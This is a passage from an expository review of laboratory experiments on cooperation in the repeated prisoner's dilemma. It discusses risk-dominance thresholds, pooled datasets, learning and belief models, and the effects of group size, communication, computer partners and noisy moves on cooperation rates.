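| not an equilibrium | 8 | 5–42% |
| an equilibrium but not risk-dominant | 5 | 0–32% |
| risk-dominant, by less than 0.2 | 14 | 30–60% |
| risk-dominant, by more than 0.2 | 5 | 68–87% |

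The 42% figure comes from a one-shot game in which g and ℓ were both small. The dividing line at 0.2 has no basis in theory, and the split looks this clean partly because that line suits the data. But the pattern does not depend on the exact line. In eight of the 19 risk-dominant treatments, fewer than half of the participants cooperated, and all eight were within 0.2 of the threshold.

These data show at most that risk dominance is close to necessary for cooperation. None of the five treatments between the thresholds came near majority cooperation, but five is a small number, and the lowest required confidence among them was 58%. No treatment in the pool fell just short of risk dominance, with a required confidence of 51% or 52%. Because cooperation changes gradually elsewhere, such a game would probably produce about as much cooperation as one that is only just risk dominant.

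### Whose data

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data, and one or both of them wrote 40% of the papers it came from. Those papers supply half of the treatments, 73% of the participants and 67% of the choices. A quirk of their laboratory, instructions or students could therefore have a large effect on the averages. However, they report that the main results held when they repeated the analysis using only other researchers' data.

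There is no sign that low cooperation in the treatments between the thresholds is peculiar to one research team. Of the 316 people in those treatments, 208 were in Dal Bó and Fréchette's own experiments and 108 were in other researchers' experiments. In the seventh supergame, about 21% of each group cooperated. The payoffs were not the same, so the close match is partly luck.

### What the regressions add

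Averages for groups of treatments cannot show whether cooperation jumps at a threshold or climbs gradually, so Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how cooperation varies with the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold, separately for games above and below it. Above the threshold, cooperation was about 10 percentage points higher for each extra 0.1 of distance in supergame 7, and about 17 points higher in supergame 15. Below it, the difference was only about 2 points, and by supergame 15 it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cooperation also jumped by 11 or 12 points at the threshold.

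The estimates for required confidence are similar to those for the other measure, except at the threshold. When cooperation is risk-dominant, lowering the required confidence by 10 points went with 9 to 11 points more cooperation. When it is not, the effect was less than half as large, and in supergame 15 it was again indistinguishable from zero. Whether cooperation jumps at the threshold depends on the measure. With required confidence there is almost no jump, because the estimated lines for the two sides nearly meet at 50%. On both measures, cooperation rises steeply beyond the threshold, so passing it by a wide margin matters more than merely passing it.

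Another regression, on 45,991 first-round choices, includes both tests, along with required confidence, the payoffs, δ and the participants' experience. In this regression, cooperation being an equilibrium adds an estimated 8 points, with a standard error of 7, so the true effect could easily be zero. This is stronger evidence for risk dominance than the two-way splits because it compares the tests while holding the other measures fixed, but it still depends on the same few treatments to tell the tests apart.

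In the regressions, giving equal weight to temptation (g) and the risk of exploitation (ℓ) describes experienced players reasonably well, although it looked arbitrary as an axiom. In supergame 15, cooperation was about 16 points lower for each increase of 1 in g and about 14 points lower for each increase of 1 in ℓ, though the estimate for ℓ is imprecise, with a standard error of 7 points. In supergame 7, with more participants and a wider range of games, the effect of ℓ was about two-thirds as large as that of g.

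The equilibrium threshold still matters. Below it, experienced players cooperate about as little as in one-shot games. The survey describes an experiment by Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel in which the payoffs changed during the session so that mutual cooperation was no longer an equilibrium, and cooperation dropped quickly. Dal Bó earlier found that people cooperate more in games with a random end than in games of the same expected length with a known last round, as equilibrium theory predicts. A later comparison using contributions to a public good found no such difference in overall contributions, although contributions fell more between the first round and the last when the end was known.

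### A larger pool of sessions

In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) tried to predict how much people would cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma before an experiment took place. They took the survey's data, left out the one-shot games, and added sessions from four later papers, for a total of 161 sessions, 2,612 participants and 232,298 choices. The survey supplied 103 of the sessions, and Dal Bó or Fréchette co-wrote two of the four later papers, so the sample is larger than the survey's but only partly independent of it.

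Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder divide the sessions into three groups, which avoids the overlap between the survey's two splits. These rates cover every round, not only the first:

| δ is | Sessions | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| below the equilibrium threshold | 20 | 10.5% |
| between the thresholds | 28 | 18.6% |
| above the risk-dominance threshold | 113 | 53.6% |

Average cooperation is 8 points higher in sessions between the thresholds than in sessions below both, and another 35 points higher in sessions above both. Removing the one-shot games does not change this pattern. The group between the thresholds is still fairly small, but it has 28 sessions, so its average no longer depends on one or two unusual ones.

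The 53.6% is again an average over very different games. When δ exceeded the risk-dominance threshold by more than 0.15, first-round cooperation rose over the course of a session. When the margin was between zero and 0.15, cooperation stayed at around 50%, and when δ was below the threshold, cooperation fell. In their online appendix, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also divide the data at a margin of 0.133, chosen to split it as evenly as possible. Participants cooperated in 32% of first rounds at or below that margin and in 70% above it.

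An analyst who guessed the average cooperation rate for every session would typically be wrong by about 23 percentage points. One who used only the distance from the risk-dominance threshold, with a straight line fitted to other sessions, would typically be wrong by 14. A harder test is to predict cooperation across a whole range of distances using only sessions outside that range. The typical error then rises to 16 points, compared with 30 for guessing the average. The distance is therefore a useful guide even to somewhat unfamiliar games, but an error of 14 or 16 points is large when the question is whether most players will cooperate.

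### Longer horizons

Until recently, nobody had tested the New York University payoffs with R = 40 or 48 at a δ above 0.75, where the margin is widest. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, filled the gap with 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. They registered their hypotheses in advance, took the design and instructions from earlier experiments, and ran up to 15 supergames per session with δ at 0.9 or 0.95. Together with data from earlier studies, their four treatments complete a set of 12 games with the same T, P and S. The table lists the games by the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold, with cooperation averaged over all rounds:

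| R | δ | Distance from threshold | Required confidence | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | −0.32 | none is enough | 8% |
| 40 | 0.5 | −0.11 | 72% | 21% |
| 32 | 0.75 | −0.07 | 81% | 19% |
| 32 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 22% | 36% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 38% | 45% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 10% | 52% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 27% | 60% |
| 40 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 9% | 80% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 5% | 83% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 16% | 68% |
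| 48 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 6% | 89% |
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 3% | 88% |

The four new treatments produced the highest cooperation rates in the table. Cooperation started at around 70% in the first supergame and reached between 86% and 99% in the last. People can therefore come close to full cooperation with anonymous strangers, without talking to them, if the conditions are favourable enough. Beyond a certain point, better conditions make little difference. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 changed cooperation by no more than 3 percentage points.

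Participants often defected in the two long-horizon games with R = 32, even though cooperation was risk-dominant. At δ = 0.9, a player needs to be only 22% confident that the partner will cooperate, yet participants cooperated in little more than a third of rounds. At δ = 0.95, where games last 20 rounds on average and the required confidence is 10%, they still cooperated only about half of the time.

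Kasberger and colleagues also had pairs of Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error what each move is worth, play the same 12 games. With standard settings, the programs cooperated less than people in every game. In the game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the programs cooperated in only 0.35% of rounds, while people cooperated 60% of the time.

The 12 games also help to separate distance from the threshold and required confidence, which are too closely correlated in the survey's data (−0.92) to compare. The game with R = 32 and δ = 0.95 requires almost the same confidence as the game with R = 40 and δ = 0.9 (10% and 9%), but people cooperated in 52% of rounds in the first and 80% in the second. Their distances from the threshold, 0.13 and 0.29, fit this difference in cooperation much better. Cooperation rises at almost every step down the table, whereas ordering the games by required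 confidence would put the two long games with R = 32 well out of place.

This comparison has weaknesses because the two long games with R = 32 were run in different laboratories and years from the four new treatments. But Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder found something similar in their larger pool, where replacing distance with required confidence made their predictions slightly less accurate. One possible reason is that players value distant rounds less than the formula assumes. A long horizon would then lower the required confidence that the formula gives, but players would still respond to the temptation to defect, which is large when R = 32.

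Required confidence is still the more practical measure outside the laboratory, but a low value isn't reassuring by itself when the gain from a single betrayal is large. The distance from the threshold is also worth checking, and a distance of less than about 0.2 is a reason to be wary.

### From players to pairs

The rates above are for individual choices, but mutual restraint requires both sides to cooperate. In the New York University game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, participants cooperated in 61% of first rounds. If the computer pairs such players at random, both cooperate in about 37% of pairs, both defect in 15%, and one cooperates while the other defects in the remaining 48%. With R = 48, where 85% cooperate, about 72% of pairs begin with mutual cooperation. With R = 32, about 7% do.

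The conditions of the game affect cooperation mainly through the players' first moves, and pairs seldom change their behaviour afterwards. In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's data, a player cooperated 97% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation and 5% of the time after a round of mutual defection. After a round in which only one player had cooperated, each cooperated about a third of the time, so the pair had roughly a one-in-ten chance of both cooperating. These rates were much the same whether cooperation was risky or safe. The outcome of the first round accounts for 58% of the variation in how much participants cooperated in the rest of a supergame, and adding the payoffs, δ and the distance from the threshold raises this by less than 1 percentage point.

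For 90% of pairs to start with mutual cooperation, about 95% of players must cooperate in the first round. Kasberger and colleagues ran four treatments, all far above the risk-dominance threshold, and even in the last supergame only one had a cooperation rate above 95%.

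## How beliefs and experience produce the pattern

Few participants could have worked out a risk-dominance threshold, and at the start of a session they do not behave as if they had. In the pooled experiments, cooperation started at 54.2% in games where it was risk-dominant and 35.6% in games where it was not, and this gap more than doubled by the seventh supergame. Most of the condition's predictive power therefore comes from what happens during play.

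### The horizon matters more with practice

Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how strongly first-round cooperation responds to δ at three points in a session, holding g and ℓ fixed. The marginal effect was 0.17 in the first supergame, 0.48 in the seventh and 0.87 in the fifteenth. Raising δ from 0.75 to 0.85, which lengthens the average game from four rounds to almost seven, would add about 2 percentage points of cooperation in the first supergame, 5 in the seventh and 9 in the fifteenth.

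Inexperience probably explains why the earliest experiments, in which people played each game only once, were discouraging. When Roth and Murnighan raised δ from 0.105 to 0.895, cooperation rose only from 19% to 36%, and in 1995 Roth still considered the evidence equivocal. Using estimates from newer experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette predict that, with the same payoffs, the same change in δ would raise cooperation by about 13 percentage points in the first supergame, close to what Roth and Murnighan found, but by 39 points in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth.

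### What moves people between supergames

A participant's experience in one supergame affects how they start the next, usually with a different partner. They are about 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate if their last partner began by cooperating, and about 6 points more likely after a supergame of 15 rounds than after one of five. Dal Bó and Fréchette obtained both estimates after controlling for the payoffs, δ and the participant's first choice of the session. Participants who cooperated in their first round of the session were 29 points more likely to cooperate later.

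A partner's choice gives participants information about the other people in the room, but the length of the last supergame doesn't help them predict the length of the next, because the computer draws each length independently. When Dal Bó asked, most participants knew how many rounds to expect. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that either the minority who misjudge the odds produce the effect of past length, or people revise their view of what cooperation is worth after seeing it succeed. A long supergame makes cooperation look better because a cooperating pair adds to its earnings every round, while a player who betrays a partner makes most of the gain at once.

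### A model of learning

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder built a model in which players simply repeat what has paid. It has six parameters, and every player follows the same rules:

1. In the first round of the first supergame, the chance of cooperating depends only on Δ, the distance of δ above or below the risk-dominance threshold.
2. In later rounds it depends only on the previous outcome. A player cooperates with probability 99.5% after mutual cooperation, 35.5% after a round in which one of the two cooperated, and 1.2% after mutual defection.
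3. When the supergame ends, the player credits its total payoff, on the normalised scale, to the first move. A running score, e, rises by 0.182 times the payoff if that move was to cooperate, and falls by the same amount if it was to defect.
4. The chance of cooperating at the start of the next supergame is 1/(1 + exp(−(−0.268 + 1.291Δ + e))).

The score starts at zero. A negative payoff reverses the effect, so a player who cooperated and lost by it becomes less cooperative.

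The threshold has little direct influence in this model. A new player cooperates with probability 43% when Δ is 0 and 53% when Δ is 0.3, and few games in the data have a Δ much above 0.3. By the last supergame of a session, experience accounts for about 88% of the differences in first-round cooperation that the model predicts between treatments.

The model simplifies by letting people learn only about their first move. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder calculated what a player could gain by learning more. Among players who behave as the model describes, one who never learned anything would earn 43.6 in a session, one who learned only about the first move would earn 54.3, and one who learned about every move would earn 55.4. If learning takes effort, players therefore have little reason to learn about later moves.

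The model was tested by simulating each session without using any of its participants' choices. The model's predictions of average cooperation were typically off by about 12 percentage points, or 13 for games unlike those used to fit it. These errors are 2 or 3 points smaller than those of predictions based only on the distance from the threshold. Machine-learning methods with more inputs did no better than the model.

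### One success and one betrayal

Suppose that g and ℓ are both 2 and δ is 0.8, which puts the game exactly at the risk-dominance threshold. Every player starts with a 43% chance of cooperating, and the first supergame lasts the expected five rounds. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder work out the first two rows below, and the others follow from the same formula:

| First supergame | Player's total payoff | Chance of cooperating next time |
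|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate throughout | 5 | 66% |
| Player betrays a cooperator, then both defect | 3 | 31% |
| Player cooperates and is betrayed, then both defect | −2 | 35% |
| Both defect throughout | 0 | 43% |

A single betrayal makes both players less cooperative, including with new partners, because the betrayer gained by defecting and the victim did not gain by cooperating. Two players who defect throughout learn nothing, because a payoff of zero does not change the score.

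The example also shows how a threshold can matter to players who never calculate it. When two cooperators meet, they earn 5 each, which together push the group towards cooperation by 10 units. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3 and the cooperator loses 2, which together push the group towards defection by 5. If half of the group began by cooperating, random matching would produce twice as many mixed pairs as cooperative ones, and the two forces would cancel. For other payoffs, they cancel when 1/(1−δ) = 1 + g + ℓ, which is the risk-dominance threshold in another form. From that starting point, cooperation would spread if δ were higher and shrink if it were lower.

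So the even odds in the formula can stand for the make-up of a new group, even if no player holds them as a belief. In the first supergame, between a third and a little over half of participants cooperate. The payoffs in real sessions fit this account. In all but one of the sessions where δ was below the risk-dominance threshold, players who began by defecting earned more than those who began by cooperating. Where δ was only slightly above the threshold, the two groups earned about the same on average, which would explain why cooperation in those sessions neither rose nor fell.

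### Similar groups can end far apart

If early payoffs matter this much, luck should too. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated 1,000 groups of 14 players in each of the six New York University games and let every group play 10,000 supergames. The intervals below leave out the highest and lowest 5% of groups:

| R | δ | Distance from threshold | Median cooperation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
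| 32 | 0.5 | −0.32 | 1% | 0–4% |
| 40 | 0.5 | −0.11 | 1% | 0–5% |
| 32 | 0.75 | −0.07 | 6% | 0–38% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 40% | 0–79% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 51% | 18–83% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 80% | 54–100% |

Cooperation is risk-dominant at 0.11 above the threshold, but identical players under the same rules can still end up cooperating either almost never or most of the time. Far below the threshold, nearly every group ends up defecting.

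Some of the luck comes from who meets whom, and this averages out in larger groups. With 100 players, the interval for the game at 0.11 narrows to 15–64%. With 1,000 players it is still 24–60%, because a run of short or long supergames affects everyone at once. The interval shrinks to 44–49% only when the simulation also gives every supergame its expected length.

Nobody has run a session of 10,000 supergames, and the simulation assumes that old experiences never lose their influence. But real sessions of the same game do drift apart, with the standard deviation of average cooperation rising from about 12 percentage points in the first half to 14 in the second. A single session at an intermediate distance is therefore weak evidence about the game, and two sessions with opposite results need not contradict each other.

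Luck can also make individuals behave differently. A player who meets a few defectors early may settle into defection even in a game where most people cooperate, so a persistent defector need not have started out any different from the others. Allowing for two kinds of learner improved the model's predictions only slightly. But the 29-point gap between people who did and did not cooperate in their first round must partly reflect differences they brought with them, because they made that first choice before they had any experience of the game.

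### What players say they expect

The model leaves out beliefs, which are the whole basis of the usual argument for risk dominance. In two experiments, participants reported what they expected their partners to do.

In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) had about 140 people play an indefinitely repeated game with δ = 0.875, g = 1 and ℓ = 1.42. Cooperation is risk-dominant in this game by a margin of 0.17, and the required confidence is only 19%. After four ordinary supergames, participants also stated in every round how likely their partner was to cooperate, and they earned money for accurate answers. Another group played a game that always lasted eight rounds.

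In the indefinite game, participants' stated beliefs were a good predictor of whether they cooperated. Among those who thought their partner had a less than even chance of cooperating in the first round, 39% cooperated themselves, compared with 94% of those who thought the chance was better than even. Beliefs predicted cooperation less well in the eight-round game, where the figures were 55% and 87%.

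The beliefs were also fairly accurate, averaging within about 2 points of actual cooperation over the first eight rounds. The main error came at the start, when participants underestimated their partners' cooperation by 11 points. They adjusted quickly, and those who cooperated in the first round while their partner defected lowered their estimate for the second round by more than 40 points. They also anticipated the end of the game. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, they put the chance that their partner would cooperate again above 95% in the indefinite game but below 60% in the game that was about to end.

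Even in the last supergame, participants' first-round beliefs differed by an average of 20 points from the share of cooperators they had met, so they were not simply reporting what they had seen. Aoyagi and colleagues also estimated which strategy each participant followed and what mix of strategies that participant expected from others. For strategies covering about 84% of participants, the choice was the best reply to those expectations or very close to it. The roughly one in ten who always defected seemed to expect everyone else to do the same, which would make their defection reasonable, but only about 9% of participants actually always defected.

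Aoyagi and colleagues attribute such lasting disagreement to a lack of evidence, because play seldom reaches the situations in which the common strategies differ. This explanation works well for Grim and tit-for-tat, which look identical until somebody defects, but less well for permanent defectors, because they could see in every new supergame that most partners began by cooperating. The estimate of these defectors' beliefs is based on about 14 people and assumes they update by Bayes' rule, so it may exaggerate their pessimism.

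*Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gill and Rosokha, 2022) examines what people expect before they have any experience. The experiment involved 394 students at Purdue University and used the New York University payoffs with δ = 0.75. The students practised against themselves, then played 25 supergames, choosing one of ten complete strategies for each. In the first and last supergames, they also estimated how many others would choose each strategy. Before anyone had met a partner, average beliefs already matched actual choices quite well, and beliefs strongly predicted cooperation. Most students also chose a strategy that did well against what they expected.

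Beliefs and behaviour then changed with experience, and beliefs became more accurate. Students who had described themselves in a questionnaire as trusting responded more strongly to cooperative partners, while less trusting students responded more strongly to uncooperative ones. By the end, the trusting students cooperated more and were more optimistic.

Stated beliefs therefore do much to explain who cooperates, but neither experiment proves that beliefs cause the choice. Participants in both experiments stated their beliefs after choosing, so some may have described their partners in a way that justified their choice. Aoyagi and colleagues also found that participants tended to overestimate how many others used their own strategy, so someone who had decided to defect for another reason might also expect others to defect.

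### Responding to risk or repeating what paid

One explanation is that people weigh the risk of meeting a defector and learn from experience how large it is. The other is that they repeat choices that have brought them good payoffs, and the risk-dominance condition happens to summarise which choices will do so. Both predict that cooperation will grow in games well above the threshold and decline in games below it, so we cannot tell them apart from average cooperation rates.

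The learning model's success is only weak evidence that people learn from payoffs rather than from beliefs, because much of its advantage comes from how it describes later rounds. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder compared it with a belief model by Dal Bó and Fréchette, in which players count how many partners began by cooperating and use the count to choose between tit-for-tat and Always Defect. The belief model's typical error was 14 points, compared with 12 for the learning model, a statistically significant difference. But in the belief model, players must also follow one of those two strategies after the first round, which describes later rounds less well. When Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tried a model that learned from payoffs but chose among similarly fixed strategies, its error was 13 points, and it was slightly worse than the belief model at predicting how cooperation changed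 over a session.

A better test would look at players who defect against a cooperator. If people repeat choices that paid well, a successful betrayal should make them less cooperative next time, as in the example above, where the chance of cooperating falls from 43% to 31%. If they update their beliefs, it should make them more cooperative, because they have just learned that some players cooperate. The 12-point effect of a cooperative partner does not distinguish between these explanations, because it averages over participants who had cooperated and those who had not.

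Beliefs and experience are both needed to explain the pattern. Gill and Rosokha could use beliefs to predict the choices of people who had not yet played with anyone and so had no past payoffs to learn from. But participants also cooperate more after an unusually long supergame, even though a player who knows the odds has no reason to. The most plausible account is that expectations guide people's first choices, and results then change both their expectations and their habits.

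How useful risk dominance is as a forecast depends on how much beliefs and experience each contribute to the pattern. If it predicts cooperation mainly because people learn from experience which choice earns more, the pattern needs many rounds of trial and error to appear, which two governments facing each other once would not have. People can weigh the risk of cooperating without that practice, but in the first supergame, when participants had no experience to draw on, risk dominance made a difference of only 19 percentage points in the cooperation rate.

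## Testing the cause by removing or adding uncertainty

If people defect because they doubt the other player will cooperate, removing that doubt should make them cooperate even when the payoffs and the horizon stay the same, and adding doubt should make them defect. The pooled experiments cannot test this well, because experimenters varied g, ℓ and δ, and g and δ also change how much a player gains by cooperating with a cooperator. Some researchers have changed the doubt more directly by enlarging the group, letting players talk, replacing the partner with a known computer program, or making moves go wrong by chance.

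### Larger groups

Marta Boczoń, Emanuel Vespa, Taylor Weidman and Alistair Wilson increased uncertainty by adding players. In the main experiment of *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (published in its final form in 2025), 252 students at the University of Pittsburgh each played 20 supergames in groups of two, four or ten, with δ = 0.75. Each player earned $20 in a round if everyone cooperated and $11 if everyone defected. Whatever the others did, a player earned X less in that round by cooperating than by defecting, where X was $9 in some treatments and $1 in others. If even one player defected, no one else could earn the $20.

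When X is $9, a player who tries to cooperate gives up $9 in the first round. If all the others cooperate, the player gains $9 in each of an expected three later rounds, for a total of $27. Trying pays if the chance that all the others will cooperate is above 9/27, or one third. With one partner, that chance is the usual required confidence. With three others who decide independently, a player must be 69% confident in each of them, because 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 is about one third. When X is $1, the chance that all the others will cooperate need only be 1/27, so the player needs 33% confidence in each of three others, or 69% in each of nine.

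This let Boczoń and her co-authors change X and the group size together while keeping the required confidence the same, or change the group size alone. They also considered players who expect all the others to do the same thing, for whom only X matters and group size makes no difference. The table gives cooperation in the last five supergames. The last column gives the prediction for later rounds based on the two-player experiments in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, given the required confidence in each player.

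| Group size | X | Required confidence in each other player | The same, if the others all act alike | First-round cooperation | Cooperation in later rounds | Predicted for later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 33% | 33% | 50% | 45% | 37% |
| 4 | $1 | 33% | 4% | 79% | 41% | 37% |
| 4 | $9 | 69% | 33% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 16% |
| 10 | $1 | 69% | 4% | 36% | 18.5% | 16% |

Going from two players to four at X = $9 almost eliminated cooperation. A player who was sure the others would cooperate had the same reason to cooperate in both treatments, so the difference must come from doubt about whether they would. In 1,145 rounds of play, all four members of a group cooperated in only one. The results also rule out the idea that players expect everyone else to act alike. Boczoń and colleagues estimated that such beliefs would need a weight of only 3% in later rounds and 9% in the first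 to explain the data.

Cooperation in later rounds was about the same in the two treatments that required 33% confidence, as the theory predicts, but first-round cooperation differed, at 50% and 79%. People seem willing to try cooperating when an attempt costs only $1, even if it will probably fail. In the groups of ten, 36% cooperated in the first round, although nobody in the last five supergames saw all nine others cooperate. So none of the 18.5% cooperation in later rounds was mutual, and it was close to the predicted 16% partly by luck. Some of it came from people who cooperated regardless of what others did, who were more common when X was $1.

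In another treatment, 64 participants played in groups of four with X = $9, and only two members had to cooperate for everyone to benefit. A player gains by cooperating only if exactly one of the other three does. If none does, the attempt fails, and if two or three do, the player can benefit without cooperating. The theory therefore predicts less cooperation than in a two-player game in which both must cooperate, and Boczoń and colleagues found less. Groups succeeded in 25.5% of late rounds, compared with 36% for pairs. Doubt about who would cooperate is one explanation, but players may also have defected because they hoped to benefit from the others' efforts.

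### Messages before play

To remove doubt, Boczoń and colleagues took the treatment with the least cooperation, groups of four with X = $9, and let the members write freely to each other before each supergame. Participants played ten supergames without messages and then ten with them. In a second version, δ was 0.5 instead of 0.75. Cooperation is then only just an equilibrium, because someone who is certain of the others earns exactly as much by cooperating as by betraying them. These are the rates in the last five supergames:

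| | No messages, δ = 0.75 | Messages, δ = 0.75 | Messages, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round cooperation | 3.5% | 98.8% | 30.0% |
| Cooperation in later rounds | 0.6% | 80.6% | 4.4% |
| Later rounds in which a player saw all three others cooperate | 0% | 75.6% | 0.2% |

The table's figures for messages come from a 2023 version of the paper. The published version's introduction rounds them to 95% and 80%. It also puts initial cooperation without messages below 1%, but in the paper's results that is the rate for later rounds.

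The messages changed no payoffs, yet cooperation rose from almost no one to almost everyone. This is the best evidence that doubt about the others stops people from cooperating when cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant. It also shows that the condition applies to tacit play, in which the parties cannot discuss what they will do, since a forecast based on it would have been badly wrong for the treatment with messages.

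Talking may do more than inform, however. Boczoń and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show how messages reduce doubt. A message might convince the reader that the writer understands the game, or it might make the writer seem less of a stranger and so easier to trust. If messages worked mainly by making people kinder, they should also have helped when δ was 0.5, because a participant who felt even slightly bound by a promise would have had reason to keep it if the others were certain to keep theirs. But at that δ any doubt makes cooperating a losing choice, and cooperation soon collapsed. Talking seems to help people act on a shared interest in cooperating, and it did little when that interest was so small.

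### The doubt that remains after talking

Messages do not make people certain that their partner will cooperate. In the experiment behind his threshold for games with communication, Andres had 132 students in Potsdam play five supergames in pairs, with δ = 0.75, g = 1 and an exploitation loss ℓ of either 1 or 8. These parameters match the two treatments in which Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo had seen cooperation rates of 40% and zero. Some participants could chat with their partner for 60 seconds before each supergame. In the first and last supergames, participants said how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate.

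| ℓ | Messages | Required confidence | Average belief, supergame 1 | Average belief, supergame 5 | First-round cooperation, supergame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 33% | 82% | 82% | 100% |
| 8 | yes | 80% | 85% | 69% | 70% |
| 1 | no | 33% | 55% | 41% | 53% |
| 8 | no | 80% | 35% | 16% | 19% |

Messages raised cooperation by about 50 percentage points whether the loss, ℓ, was small or large. Participants also became more confident that their partners would cooperate, as expected if messages work by reducing doubt. Some doubt must have remained, because ℓ still mattered. With messages, 30% of participants defected when the loss was large and nobody did when it was small.

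The conversations also suggest that some doubt remained. Andres used a machine-learning algorithm to sort them into two groups by the words they contained. In one group, people mostly agreed to cooperate, using words such as "perfect" and "super". In the other, they also discussed defection and often used the words "risk" and "trust". In late supergames, participants in the second group were less confident and cooperated less.

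For players who have talked, Andres therefore sets the confidence level used in his threshold between 50% and 100%, and suggests 90% as a typical value. At 90%, the threshold is 0.53 when ℓ is 1 and 0.65 when ℓ is 8. In the experiment δ was above both thresholds, so cooperation meets his condition in both games. Cooperation does not meet the usual risk-dominance condition when ℓ is 8, yet 70% of participants cooperated in that game.

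The weak point is the choice of 90%, because participants' average beliefs after talking were lower, between 69% and 85%. At 69%, the figure for the last supergame with the large loss, the threshold would be 0.82 and cooperation would fail the test. Beliefs varied widely around that average, though, so many of those who cooperated were probably much more confident. The sample is also small, because participants met only others in their own group of six, which leaves five independent groups in three of the treatments and seven in the other. The experiment does establish fairly well that how much a player loses by being betrayed still matters after people have talked. Using the threshold requires a separate estimate of how much the talks have raised each side's confidence.

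### A partner with a known strategy

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed doubt about the partner by having participants play against a computer program that they knew would follow Grim. The payoffs were 120 points for T, 75 for R, 30 for P and 15 for S, so g is 1 and ℓ is one third. Between two people, cooperation would be an equilibrium from δ = 0.5 and risk-dominant from 0.57. Only the first threshold matters here, because the program always starts by cooperating. A participant should cooperate in every round when δ is above 0.5 and defect in every round when it is below. Participants also have no reason to be kind, since defecting against a program hurts nobody.

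Participants faced different values of δ in different supergames. The experiment had two groups of students, one of which played mostly longer games, and a group of online workers from a more varied population. First-round cooperation rose steeply with δ:

| δ | Students | Online workers | Students, longer games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 74% | – |
| 0.85 | – | – | 78% |

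About a quarter of participants still defected in the first round when δ was well above the threshold, even though this lowered the points they could expect. At δ = 0.7, a participant can expect 250 points from always cooperating and 190 from defecting at once. At 0.85, the figures are 500 and 290. Duffy and colleagues calculate that risk aversion would have to be implausibly strong to justify defecting in these games. Doubt about the partner therefore cannot explain all of people's failures to cooperate with each other.

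Doubt about the partner's strategy does seem to explain a good part of the failures to cooperate. With these payoffs, a δ of 0.7 is 0.13 above the risk-dominance threshold. About 75% of participants cooperated at that δ when they knew their partner's strategy, compared with 30–60% in the pooled experiments between people at margins below 0.2. A δ of 0.85 is 0.28 above the threshold, and the 78% who cooperated there is within the 68–87% range that people reached with each other at margins above 0.2. So knowing the partner's strategy appears to have helped most where cooperating was riskier, as it should if doubt is the cause. The comparison is rough because the payoffs, the participants and the amount of practice all differed.

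Participants did worse in later rounds. Only 1–3% made the best choice in every round of every supergame, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. Between 40% and 54% of participants, depending on the group, cooperated at least once after they had already defected, which is pointless against a program that always defects once a participant has defected. Many others began by cooperating and then defected in a round they guessed would be the last, even though the chance of another round never changed. Participants did this more often as they gained experience.

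These mistakes also matter for the usual argument. A player who works out that the partner would gain by cooperating still has reason to worry, because the partner may not realize this or may try to stop cooperating just before the end. Some of the doubt that the risk-dominance condition measures is therefore about the partner's competence, and it would remain even if both sides knew each other's interests perfectly.

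### Moving in turn

Players can also remove some of the doubt by taking turns within each round. The second player sees the first player's move before choosing, so only the first risks cooperating with a defector in that round, and that risk is smaller than when both move at once. In the New York University game with R = 32 and δ = 0.75, a player who moves at the same time as the partner needs to be 81% confident that the partner will cooperate, largely because defecting on a cooperator earns an extra 18 points. A first mover cannot earn those points, because a partner who follows Grim would see the defection and defect in the same round. Cooperating with such a partner therefore earns 7 points more per round than mutual defection, or 28 points over the four expected rounds, while the possible loss is still 13. The first mover needs only 13/(13 + 28), or 32%, confidence.

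The equilibrium threshold does not change, because the second player can still betray the first and take the 18 points. Taking turns therefore makes cooperation much less risky but no easier to sustain in equilibrium, which is why Ghidoni and Suetens (2022) used it to test the theory. According to *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, they found that the theory predicts cooperation better in later rounds than in the first, as it does in the larger groups. It may therefore be easier to forecast whether an attempt at cooperation will succeed than whether anyone will make one.

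### When moves go wrong

In the experiments described so far, every defection was deliberate and the partner always saw it. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) ran treatments in which each move had a one in eight or one in sixteen chance of being reversed. Players knew when this had happened to their own move but not to their partner's, so they could not tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one. Bigoni and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, report that participants were more lenient and more forgiving than in games without such errors. Many did not retaliate after a first defection, and many tried to return to cooperation after punishing one. *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama, 2016) reports another experiment with unreliable observation and also estimates that a significant proportion of participants followed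 generous strategies.

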